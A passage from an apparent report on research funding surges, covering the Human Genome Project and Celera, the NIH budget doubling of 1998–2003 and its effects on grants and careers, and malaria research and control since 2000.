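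In 1998 the planners gave other reasons for the faster schedule. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* credits better technology, experience from pilot projects and help from foreign partners. Public officials had an obvious motive not to credit a competitor, but the leaders of several large centers had been asking for a faster schedule since the mid-1990s, and the new machines would have sped up the work anyway.

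Celera probably brought the public draft forward by a year or more. Its effect on the completion date is less clear, since falling costs might have allowed an early finish without it. The public centers could respond quickly only because they had spent years building up staff and methods. Celera also benefited from the public funding, because it used the public project's data to assemble its own draft.

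### Daily release of data

From 1991 the American project gave its laboratories six months to release their data. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed to post new sequence online within 24 hours, long before publication. Funders had made this formal policy by early 1998, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). Laboratories that broke the rule could expect it to count against them in their next grant application.

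Celera let academics use its data free for noncommercial research, but drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license. The restrictions on each gene lasted until the public project sequenced it too, which was widely expected to happen by 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 genes, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. Between 2001 and 2009, an average of 1.2 papers linked each of these genes to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

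This comparison is not quite fair, because public laboratories had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first. Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once the restrictions ended. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown similar interest in both groups before 2001. The later group caught up in new papers per year, but scientists still knew less about what its genes did. The results were consistent with the extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year. Across her tests, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20% to 30%.

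Some scientists may have worked on other genes, in which case the loss to research as a whole was smaller. The estimate also does not show that Celera slowed science down, because Williams compares Celera's restrictions with a world in which Celera sequenced the same genes and everyone could use them freely. Without Celera, scientists might have had to wait for the public project to sequence those genes. She suggests that a government could have secured both early sequencing and free use by paying Celera to release its data.

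Gene patents seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams found that patents on genes had, on average, no important effect on later research (*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, 2015). For funders, the terms of access to data therefore matter more than ownership in general.

### The fall in cost after 2003

The NIH's genome institute has tracked what its centers would spend to sequence one human genome. The figures here come from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

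| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2003 | $40 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

If the cost had fallen only as fast as the cost of computing, it would still have been about $78,000 in 2022. (The figures leave out most of the work of analyzing the data.)

The cost of sequencing fell fastest after 2007, dropping a hundredfold in two years, when the NIH's sequencing centers switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. By then the NIH was spending about $120 million a year on the centers, down from a peak of $199 million in 2002. Cheaper machines lowered the cost far more than larger operating budgets did.

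In 2004 the NIH began a separate program of technology grants, which aimed to cut the cost of sequencing a human genome a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five. The cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on schedule, and came close to $1,000 in 2015, about a year late. Schloss, the program's director, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the program helped pay for versions of virtually all the newer commercial sequencing methods. Of the 67 scientists who received grants, 35 had never had NIH funding before, and many came from physics and engineering.

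Companies also deserve much of the credit. The DNA sequencing machines that came to dominate the market originated at Solexa, a British firm. But some of the technology goes back to the genome project. In 1995 the NIH gave David Deamer and Daniel Branton a grant to try reading DNA by pulling it through a tiny pore, and twenty years later a company began selling machines based on this idea.

The surge can be credited with the first human sequence, cheaper sequencing up to 2003 and some early work on new methods. Most of the later fall in cost was due to the technology grants and private investment. The cheaper machines that came later produced short reads, which were much easier to put in order with an existing human sequence as a guide. If the government had tried to save most of its money by waiting for these machines, they would have been less useful, and companies would have had less reason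 to build them.

The 2003 sequence met the project's target, which covered only the gene-containing regions, but about 8% of the genome was still missing or unreliable. Much of this was repetitive DNA that short reads could not resolve. In 2022 an international team published the first complete sequence of a human genome, using newer machines that read much longer stretches of DNA.

### The economic return

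A famous estimate puts the project's return at $141 for every dollar spent. *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011), by the research organization Battelle, attributes $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010 to genome sequencing and the research and industry around it. The report compares this with the $3.8 billion of federal spending, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars. The charitable foundation of Life Technologies, which sold sequencing equipment, commissioned the report.

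Drake reported in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* that economists doubted Battelle's figure. Battelle used an input-output model, which adds up an industry's sales, its suppliers' sales, and the sales that result when employees spend their wages. This method counts a project scientist's salary as a benefit, although it is a cost. It also leaves out what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. The model attributes the whole genomics industry to the government's early spending, although companies and other countries invested heavily too.

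The choice of which costs to count can alone change the estimated return greatly. In 2013 Battelle raised its estimate to $965 billion, or $178 per dollar spent on the project, in an update for a group that lobbies for NIH funding. But the federal government had spent $14.5 billion on genomics by 2012, according to Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution*. Dividing by that total cuts the return to about $67 per dollar. Both figures are far above the $2 to $5 that Clancy's studies suggest for government research in general. Battelle's numbers are more useful as a measure of the size of the genomics industry than of the return on the project.

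The model could also leave out benefits. A longer life is worth a great deal to a patient but adds little to anyone's sales, and a free sequence has no sales. A proper estimate would have to value better health and work out how much later it would have come without the project, and there is no reliable figure for either.

### Medical uses and familiar genes

In 2003 Collins and his colleagues expected genome science to "soon" begin revealing the hereditary factors in heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who worked on the NIH program, write that most of the health benefits began to appear only years later. Researchers had to compare many people's DNA to find which differences matter for a disease, and sequencing even 100 genomes in 2003 would have cost about $4 billion. They reduced the cost by testing only selected positions in each person's DNA. Such studies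 have now linked more than 70,000 variants to human traits and diseases, but scientists still understand most of these links poorly.

Doctors now use sequencing to diagnose rare inherited diseases and to choose drugs for some cancers. These uses depended on both the first human genome sequence and the later fall in the cost of sequencing, so only part of the benefit is due to the project.

The sequence gave scientists access to thousands of genes that nobody had studied, but much of the research remained concentrated on a few genes. In Williams's data, genes averaged 2.2 papers each between 2001 and 2009, but the median gene had none and the most studied had 231. About 70% of the genes used in diagnostic tests by 2009 had appeared in more than ten papers before 2001.

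Some of this concentration makes sense, because certain genes matter much more to health than others, and a known link to a disease is a good reason to study a gene further. The data stop in 2009 and cover only papers in one catalog of genes and traits, so they may miss early laboratory work on unfamiliar genes. Still, they suggest that researchers often needed some evidence of what a new gene did, as well as its sequence, before they would study it. The project's count of finished bases did not measure that evidence.

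## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998 to 2003

Between 1998 and 2003 the NIH's yearly budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The bomb and Moon programs had each aimed at one goal, but this money went to a whole field, and scientists proposed most of the projects themselves. Because its success didn't depend on any single discovery, the doubling is the clearest test of how fast science can absorb money.

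### Five years of growth, then a freeze

In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and the Bush administration completed the doubling in 2003. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen put the real increase at 66%, after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research.

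The budget then grew by 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and not at all in the next two years. By 2007 inflation had reduced its real value by about 11%. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the budget rose by 66% and then fell by 11%, which left it 48% above where it started. This seems to contradict their statement that the fall undid much of the increase. Much of the trouble came from the sudden end of growth.

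### Why fast growth costs more

An expanding laboratory has to find and train people, buy equipment and reorganize its work. These adjustment costs probably rise faster than the rate of growth, since opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Economists often model the cost as the square of the number of teams hired in a year. Hiring ten teams in one year then costs 10² = 100 units, while hiring two a year for five years costs 5 × 2² = 20.

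But slow hiring also means most teams start later. The table shows the total work done in the first five years, assuming each year's new teams start in January.

| Hiring plan | Adjustment cost | Team-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams in the first year | 100 | 50 |
| Five a year for two years | 50 | 45 |
| Two a year for five years | 20 | 30 |

Hiring over two years instead of five costs 30 units more and gains 15 team-years, so it is worthwhile if a team-year is worth more than 2 units after running costs. Hiring everyone at once costs another 50 units and gains only 5 more team-years, so a team-year would have to be worth more than 10 units.

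In a war or an epidemic, early work can easily be worth that much. The NIH's work was urgent too, because people were dying of the diseases it studied. But most of its money paid for basic research, whose benefits often take decades to arrive, and it had no deadline in 2003. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, which *Issues in Science and Technology* published as a shorter version of Freeman and Van Reenen's study, accepts that sharp increases are sometimes better but argues that gradual ones are usually more efficient.

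The quadratic rule is only a convenient assumption, but most studies find that adjustment costs are larger for research than for other kinds of investment.

Fast growth also causes trouble when it ends. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% of them leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years, it has to add 100 a year and replace those who leave, which takes 150 to 170 newcomers a year. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year to stay that size. Demand for new scientists falls by more than half even if nobody cuts the budget, while people who started training during the boom are still arriving.

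### Grants and careers after the freeze

Young biomedical scientists usually spend several years as postdocs in a senior scientist's laboratory before seeking their own grants. The number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% during the doubling, and much of the growth came from abroad. About three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research positions.

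To run a laboratory, most of these scientists needed an R01, the NIH's standard grant for a scientist's own project. The table shows what happened to proposals for new R01 projects, including those from established scientists.

| Year | Proposals | Awards | Success rate | Success rate of first submissions | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | $217,000 |
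| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | $383,000 |

In 2006 the NIH made only 4% more of these awards than in 1997, although its budget had about doubled. The average award had grown by two thirds, and much of the 2006 budget was already committed to earlier projects because grants usually ran for four or five years.

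Scientists sent in more proposals as their chances fell. A scientist who needs one grant to keep a laboratory open has good reason to try several times. If each proposal has an independent 24% chance, two proposals give a 42% chance of at least one award. At 16%, it takes three to reach about the same odds. Scientists who won a new award in 2007 had needed an average of 2.1 submissions, up from 1.6 in 1997. Rewriting proposals delayed some projects by perhaps a year and left scientists less time to review one another's work.

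The National Science Foundation, which funds research outside medicine, had the same problem, although its budget did not double. It raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time applying. The number of awards rose by only 13%, the success rate fell from 30% to 21%, and scientists wrote more proposals.

The success rate for scientists seeking their first R01 fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. For scientists the NIH had funded before, it fell from 35.1% to 23.6%, a slightly larger proportional drop. But newcomers had more to lose, because without a first grant they might never run a laboratory. The NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9%.

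Some of these problems predate the doubling. The average age at which scientists received a first R01 rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005, and most of that rise came before 1998. Freeman and Van Reenen complain that the NIH did not use the new money to improve young scientists' prospects. Those prospects have not recovered since. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, the NIH's former head of external research discusses why the agency now funds only about 10% of applications and why scientists wait until their mid-40s for a first independent award.

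Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant during a boom and having universities save the extra money, which could then support researchers when growth ends. They also recommend choosing a sustainable level of research and moving toward it smoothly, instead of making a doubled budget the goal.

The freeze after 2003 was mild compared with the collapse in energy research funding in the 1980s and left most existing grants in place. More recent NIH cuts have been much more abrupt. By May 2025, the government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Ending a grant early can waste the money already spent on an unfinished study, whereas a freeze mainly hurts people waiting for their first grant.

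### Did the doubling produce more science?

It is hard to find evidence in the publication record that the doubling sped up discovery, although most biomedical scientists believed it had. In *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), the biophysicist Frederick Sachs counted papers by keyword. The number of American papers about neurons grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. Output also grew in countries where research budgets had not doubled, and American output did not fall when the NIH's budget stopped growing.

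Sachs's test is crude. It doesn't measure the quality of the papers, and the number of journals in the index he used was growing quickly. Some of the benefits may have come later. Medical schools committed $15 billion to new research buildings between 1998 and 2007, compared with $3.2 billion between 1990 and 1997, and a building can support research for decades. But the schools then needed grants to fill the new laboratories, which increased competition for funding after 2003.

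Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study in which Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning a grant had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. The comparison probably understates the value of the money, since those who narrowly missed could apply again or find other funding.

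In the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) studied 2,051 scientists who received their first R01 between 1995 and 1997 and 2,868 who received theirs between 2001 and 2003. He matched both groups to scientists with similar records but no R01, then compared their work over the next five years. Winning the grant was associated with 14% fewer papers, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty after the budget increase than before it. He measured novelty by counting new combinations of the subject terms that librarians assign to each paper.

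The advantage of having an R01 shrank even though the grant winners' output rose slightly. A typical winner in the earlier group published about 18 papers in five years, and a typical winner in the later group about 19. The matched scientists went from about five papers to about six, a much larger gain in proportion. Citations followed a similar pattern. The matched scientists often had smaller NIH grants, so the doubling could have helped them too, in which case a narrower gap would not be a sign of harm. The finding on novelty is more worrying, because novelty fell among the winners themselves, and by more than in the comparison group.

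Lerchenmueller thinks that the best scientists chose safer projects because funding was easier to get. The relative decline was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest. But funding did not become much easier to get for the people he studied. According to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the success rate for first-time applicants was about 19% in 1995–1997 and 21% in 2001–2003. Such a small change seems unlikely to have made scientists much more cautious.

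### Pay and the cost of changing topics

Increases in research funding can also go to higher pay instead of more research. Salaries make up most research spending, and training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in funding leaves employers competing for scientists who are already trained. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay. He argued that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high. If a study that ignored this effect put the return at $3 per dollar, the true figure would be between $2 and $2.30.

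The pay increases went mainly to people whose skills the military needed. The journalist Virginia Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that aeronautical and electrical engineers gained, while civil and mining engineers did not. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers. Private companies also had to pay more, so public spending could reduce the research they did.

Later evidence points the other way. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defense spending across rich countries and found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 4.3% more of their own money on research (summarized in ITIF 2019). According to their abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, companies employed more researchers rather than only paying higher salaries. The effect on pay was probably also weaker in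 biomedicine than in defense, because American laboratories could recruit postdocs from abroad.

The doubling let most scientists continue with their own topics, but a surge aimed at one problem may require some of them to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how hard it is to get scientists to do this, using NIH calls for proposals on particular topics, each with its own money set aside. Myers compared how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier papers with whether that scientist applied.

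Scientists cared much more about how closely a topic matched their own work than about the money. In Myers's data, a one-standard-deviation change in topic influenced their decisions as much as a fourfold change in funding. In the abstract of his 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that such a change would require an extra $1 million a year.

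One standard deviation is not a big change. In an example from Myers, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next step, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Scientists may resist even this change because they have specialized knowledge, instruments that can cost over $100,000 each, and interests of their own. These estimates are for established scientists, and attracting students who have not yet specialized may be much cheaper.

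### Evidence that extra grants pay off

The best evidence in favor of more NIH funding comes from a quirk in how the agency awards grants. A panel of specialists ranks proposals on a scientific subject such as cell signaling, but the money comes from an institute for a disease such as cancer. The institute compares the ranks its proposals received from different panels and funds the best until its money runs out. A proposal ranked in the top 15% by its panel might therefore be funded if the institute's cutoff is 16% but not if it is 14%. As a result, two research areas with equally good proposals can receive different amounts largely by luck.

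Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area leads to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. Half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the institute was paying to study, so an evaluation of the target disease alone would have missed them. The estimate allows for the possibility that public money replaces private research. Sampat, who worked on the study, reports in *Taking Stock* that the final version, published in 2019, gives the same figure. Sampat also warns that patents are an incomplete measure of better health.

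Lower-ranked grants can matter too. After the government proposed cutting the NIH's budget by 40%, Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Sampat identified the grants made between 1980 and 2007 that would have been lost if the agency had always been 40% smaller. They found that more than half of the new drugs approved since 2000 had patents citing research from at least one of those grants, as MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports. This does not mean that half the drugs would not exist. A patent can cite many papers, and the threatened grants supported at least a quarter of the cited papers for only about 12% of the drugs. Only fourteen drugs had patents that directly acknowledged support from these grants, according to the abstract quoted by Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*

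These results are compatible with the doubling's disappointing record, partly because they measure the effect of smaller changes. A research area that receives an extra $10 million can hire people from neighboring areas without much effect on pay. When every area grows at once, they all compete for the same people. Multiplying 2.3 patents per $10 million by the $13 billion that the doubling added to the yearly budget gives about 3,000 extra patents a year, but that calculation assumes that hiring stays as easy when all laboratories expand together.

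Papers and patents also measure different things. A grant might lead to a few papers that companies find very useful without noticeably changing the national number of papers. Even if higher pay and adjustment costs consume a third of the money, the rest can still buy valuable research.

Myers found that the scientists who answered targeted calls were more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost of attracting them. Most scientists will not change their research topic much for money, but a small call needs to attract only a few good people who already work on something related. A much larger program would have to recruit people whose work is less related, probably by offering more money. Science as a whole also gains less than the program does, since productive scientists would have done good work on something else.

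## Malaria research and control since 2000

Malaria, a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes, killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Donors have twice raised large sums quickly to fight it, first for an eradication campaign that failed in the 1960s and again after 2000. The money raised since 2000 has paid for research and for control, meaning the nets, drugs and spraying that protect people now.

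### The eradication campaign of 1955 to 1969

DDT made eradication look possible. When sprayed on the inside walls of houses, it killed mosquitoes for six months to a year, whereas the earlier insecticide had to be sprayed weekly. Several countries stopped malaria this way, and it did not always return when spraying ended. But DDT-resistant mosquitoes appeared in Greece in 1951, and campaigners argued that the world should act before DDT stopped working. In 1955 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a global eradication program.

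*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the programme's planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to know. International money went only to countries that adopted the standard spraying plan. These countries gave up older methods such as draining marshes, and the campaign preferred newly trained staff to experienced malaria specialists, who tended to adapt the plan to local conditions. Critics pointed out in 1955 that nobody knew how to stop malaria in tropical Africa.

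The campaign did best in countries that already had good control programs. *The Global Health System* credits it with considerable success in 25 countries. Elsewhere, some mosquitoes became resistant to DDT or avoided sprayed walls, and some parasites became resistant to chloroquine, a product of the American wartime drug program. Many health services were too weak to find the last cases. The United States, which had provided over 85% of the money in WHO's special malaria account, stopped paying in 1963. Sri Lanka had been a model for the campaign until a severe epidemic struck in 1968. The next year WHO's members accepted that, for the time being, many countries could control malaria but not eradicate it.

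The campaign also harmed research, because few people saw a reason to study a disease that seemed about to disappear. Support for research recovered only when the US Army needed new malaria drugs in Vietnam. "It took 10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend," the malaria specialist Ian McGregor wrote. Donors meanwhile lost interest in malaria control, giving less than $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994.

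### Research money and control money after 2000

According to audits, the world spent about $84 million on malaria research in 1993 (roughly $180 million in 2024 dollars), about $323 million in 2004 (roughly $540 million), and $736 million in 2024. The audits used different methods, but spending seems to have grown about fourfold after inflation between 1993 and 2024.

International funding for malaria control rose about twentyfold between 2000 and 2015, much faster than research funding. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* estimates that donors and affected countries together spent $68 billion on control from 2000 to 2024.

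| | Control | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2024 | $3.9 billion | $736 million |
| WHO's estimate of yearly need | $9.3 billion by 2025 | $851 million |
| Largest sources in 2024 | Affected countries 44%, United States 36% | NIH 27%, companies 25%, Gates Foundation 24% |

The Gates Foundation, which started in 2000, has mattered most in research. The Global Fund, created in 2001, collects money mainly from governments and gives it to national programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. It paid out $1.2 billion for malaria in 2024. The US President's Malaria Initiative followed in 2005 and became the main channel for direct American aid, which totaled $813 million in 2024. The United States also gives to the Global Fund, so its 36% share includes both direct aid and money sent through the Fund.

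### What control achieved by 2015

Most of the tools for malaria control existed before the surge in funding, so the new money could produce results quickly. Chinese scientists had discovered the drug artemisinin in the 1970s, and trials in the 1980s and 1990s had shown that insecticide-treated nets saved children's lives.

In *The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa* (2015), Bhatt, Weiss and colleagues used surveys because African health records were too incomplete to show how many people had malaria. They collected infection data from 27,573 places and information on nets and treatment from over a million households. From these they estimated how much infection fell as nets, artemisinin drugs and spraying became more common, allowing for climate and social conditions. They then mapped estimated infection for each year from 2000 to 2015, both with these measures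 and as it would have been without them. To convert infections into cases of illness, they used models fitted to data from 30 sites where researchers had followed people over time.

"The effect of malaria control on *Plasmodium falciparum* in Africa between 2000 and 2015", published in *Nature* in 2015, found that the share of children aged 2 to 10 who carried the parasite fell from 33% to 16% over that period, and that cases fell from 321 to 192 per 1,000 people a year. Control prevented an estimated 663 million cases, with a plausible range of 542 to 753 million. Nets accounted for 68% of these, artemisinin drugs for 22% and spraying for 10%. Countries had used nets earlier and more widely than the other tools, so the larger share doesn't show that nets were the best value.

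The estimate is accurate only if the model accounted for everything else that reduced malaria. If villages that received nets also got better houses or clinics that the model missed, the estimate overstates the effect of nets. Even if the estimate is right, control explains only part of the decline. *Malaria*, a review of progress to 2015, reports that sub-Saharan Africa had 943 million fewer cases than it would have had at 2000 rates, so control accounted for about 70% of the difference. Economic growth and the move to cities probably contributed to the rest.

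WHO estimates that 14 million fewer people died of malaria between 2000 and 2024 than would have at the death rates of 2000. If malaria control accounts for 70% of this reduction, it cost about $7,000 per death prevented. That is a very good average return, but the return on an extra billion dollars now could be different.

### Why progress stalled

Since 2015 the worldwide rate of malaria has risen from 59 to 64 cases per 1,000 people at risk, and the death rate has fallen only from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000. WHO's goal was to cut both rates by 75% by 2025.

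Population growth explains why yearly deaths rose from 578,000 to 610,000 while the death rate fell. It may also have raised the worldwide case rate, which increased even though Africa's fell by 2%. Africa's population is growing faster than most other malarial regions' populations, so a growing share of the people at risk live where the disease is most common.

Malaria funding in Africa fell from $2.71 per person at risk in 2015 to $2.13 in 2020. Control is also expensive to maintain because a net lasts only about three years. A country with 30 million people at risk and one net for every two people must replace 5 million nets a year to keep the same coverage. If its population grows by 2.5% a year, it will need 28% more nets after ten years. This fits the trend in Africa, where the share of people at risk who sleep under a treated net has stayed at about half since 2015.

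Insecticide resistance made each net less effective. WHO reports that 48 of the 53 countries that tested their mosquitoes between 2020 and 2024 confirmed resistance to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides for nets. In a trial in Tanzania, children who received nets with an additional insecticide had 44% fewer malaria cases over two years than children who received standard nets. Resistance to the drug artemisinin is a serious threat, but it can't explain much of a plateau that began around 2015. WHO lists only four African countries where studies have confirmed it, and so far it is partial.

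Less evidence supports the idea that the surge simply used up the easy gains. Consistent with this idea, 37 countries had fewer than 1,000 cases in 2024, compared with 13 in 2000, and eleven African countries now have about two thirds of all cases and deaths. But some of the places with the most malaria also improved early on. Bhatt and colleagues found that the share of Africans living where at least half of children carried the parasite fell from 33% to 9% by 2015. Campaigns may still have reached the easiest households first.

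Flat funding and insecticide resistance are the best-supported explanations. Each makes the other worse, because nets that kill resistant mosquitoes cost more. If they are the main causes, extra money for control could still have a high marginal return. Local crises matter too. Ethiopia and Madagascar accounted for over half of the increase in cases between 2023 and 2024.

### Two vaccines and better nets

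Scientists at the company now called GSK created the RTS,S vaccine in 1987 and developed it with the US Army. Its main trial ran from 2009 to 2014 and included 15,459 infants and young children in seven African countries. Four doses reduced malaria cases by 36% over four years in children who started vaccination at 5 to 17 months old. Protection was weaker in younger infants and faded with time. WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, after large pilot programs in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. Deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13% among children old enough for the vaccine, although many did not receive every dose.

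The University of Oxford's R21 vaccine targets the same parasite protein as RTS,S. In a trial of about 4,800 children, three doses reduced cases over a year by 75% where children received them just before the malaria season, and by 68% where malaria spreads all year. No trial has shown that either vaccine is superior. R21's figures look much better, but they cover only the first year, when RTS,S also works best. R21's clear advantage is its price of about $3 to $4 a dose, compared with about $10 for RTS,S. By 2026, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

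RTS,S took 34 years partly because malaria is hard to vaccinate against. The parasite has over 5,000 genes and changes form as it moves from the skin to the liver and then the blood. People can catch malaria repeatedly, so researchers had no example of complete natural immunity to copy. They could test a vaccine quickly, however, by having infected mosquitoes bite volunteers, who then took drugs to cure any infection. RTS,S protected six of seven volunteers in a study published in 1997, but researchers still had to find out how well it worked in African children.

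Funding was an early problem for the malaria vaccine RTS,S because a vaccine for poor children was unlikely to make much profit. The Gates Foundation began supporting it, through a nonprofit partner, only in 2001. Much of the time after that went to testing the vaccine in adults, then in children and then in infants, and each trial had to run long enough for many participants to catch malaria. European regulators gave a favorable opinion in 2015, but the phase 3 trial had left questions about meningitis and about deaths among girls. WHO asked for pilot programs to settle these questions, and they began only in 2019. Emergency funding later let the makers of COVID-19 vaccines overlap trial stages. R21, a newer malaria vaccine, took less than ten years to go from its first human trial to WHO's recommendation, helped by what researchers had learned from RTS,S.

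Other research may have helped more people so far. Nets designed for insecticide-resistant mosquitoes rose from 10% of nets shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 to 84% in 2024. Researchers also showed that giving children older malaria drugs every month during the rainy season prevents most cases. Programs that do this reached about 170,000 children in 2012 and 54 million in 2024.

### Eradication or control

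In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, a goal that few experts had taken seriously since the 1960s. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* points out that WHO had never officially abandoned the goal. *The central role of national programme management* mentions a later proposal to eradicate the disease by 2040.

Supporters of eliminating malaria argue that controlling it costs money forever and becomes harder as resistance spreads. They can also point to countries that have stayed free of malaria for decades, which *A sticky situation* calls unexpectedly stable. There are exceptions, such as Iran, which had no local cases for several years and then recorded about 6,000 between 2022 and 2024.

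Skeptics answer that the tools are not good enough. In 2020 a WHO advisory group concluded that malaria could not be eradicated in the near future, and advised countries to focus on getting control back on track. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021) describes the related risk of missing an eradication deadline. The polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but wild polio was still circulating in two countries in 2019.

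Eradication would probably not pay for itself through savings on control. If control costs $4 billion a year forever, those payments are worth $80 billion today at 5% interest. A 25-year eradication campaign at $10 billion a year, about what WHO estimates malaria programs will need in 2030, would cost $141 billion on the same basis. The case for eradication therefore depends on how many more lives it would save than good control, and on its chance of success.

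### Dependence on a few donors

In a memorandum that became public in 2008, Arata Kochi, then head of WHO's malaria program, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance was discouraging independent thinking. He wrote that leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel" with linked funding, which gave them a reason to protect one another's work. He also thought the foundation was pushing WHO, on weak evidence, to recommend routine preventive drugs for infants.

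Defenders of the foundation reply that it brought money to a neglected field and that outside experts review its grants. WHO recommended the preventive drugs in 2010, which counts somewhat against Kochi's example. The foundation also provides less research money than the NIH, but its choices clearly affect what scientists study. Funding for antibodies and similar products more than doubled in 2024, mainly because the foundation gave more to its own research institute for one early trial. The number of funders giving at least $1 million a year fell from 34 in 2018 to 25 in 2024.

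Nobody can count the ideas that scientists dropped because one funder disliked them, so the malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s is clearer evidence that concentrated funding can narrow a field. In that case, governments and UN agencies were responsible. The greatest harm came from making money conditional on a single plan, and any large funder can avoid doing so by funding competing approaches.

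Recent aid cuts have also exposed malaria control's dependence on the United States. In 2024 the United States provided about $1.4 billion for malaria control, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Canada together provided nearly $400 million. If the United States halved its contribution, the other five would have to nearly triple theirs to replace the money. In 2025 the American government suspended or canceled many health projects, and development aid from all donors fell by 21%. The Global Fund reports a $1.4 billion reduction in the programs it supports against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

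The effect on malaria is not yet clear, because WHO's latest worldwide estimates stop at 2024. WHO found shortages and disruption in 2025, but emergency measures kept most net and preventive drug campaigns roughly on schedule. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), Sands predicted more cases and deaths that year. He runs the Global Fund, which was seeking money at the time.

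Malaria cases have recently risen in some countries and fallen in others. Botswana's cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026), but allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) names climate change as well as funding cuts as a threat in the region. In Burkina Faso, cases fell by 32% and deaths by 44% from 2024 to 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi's cases fell from 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. Officials quoted in allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) attributed much of the drop to nets they had distributed in 2024 and 2025.

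Nets distributed before the cuts will protect people for two or three years, so much of the damage may appear only when the nets wear out. The damage may also be hard to detect, because the cuts weakened disease monitoring and led countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys.

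## COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 to 2021

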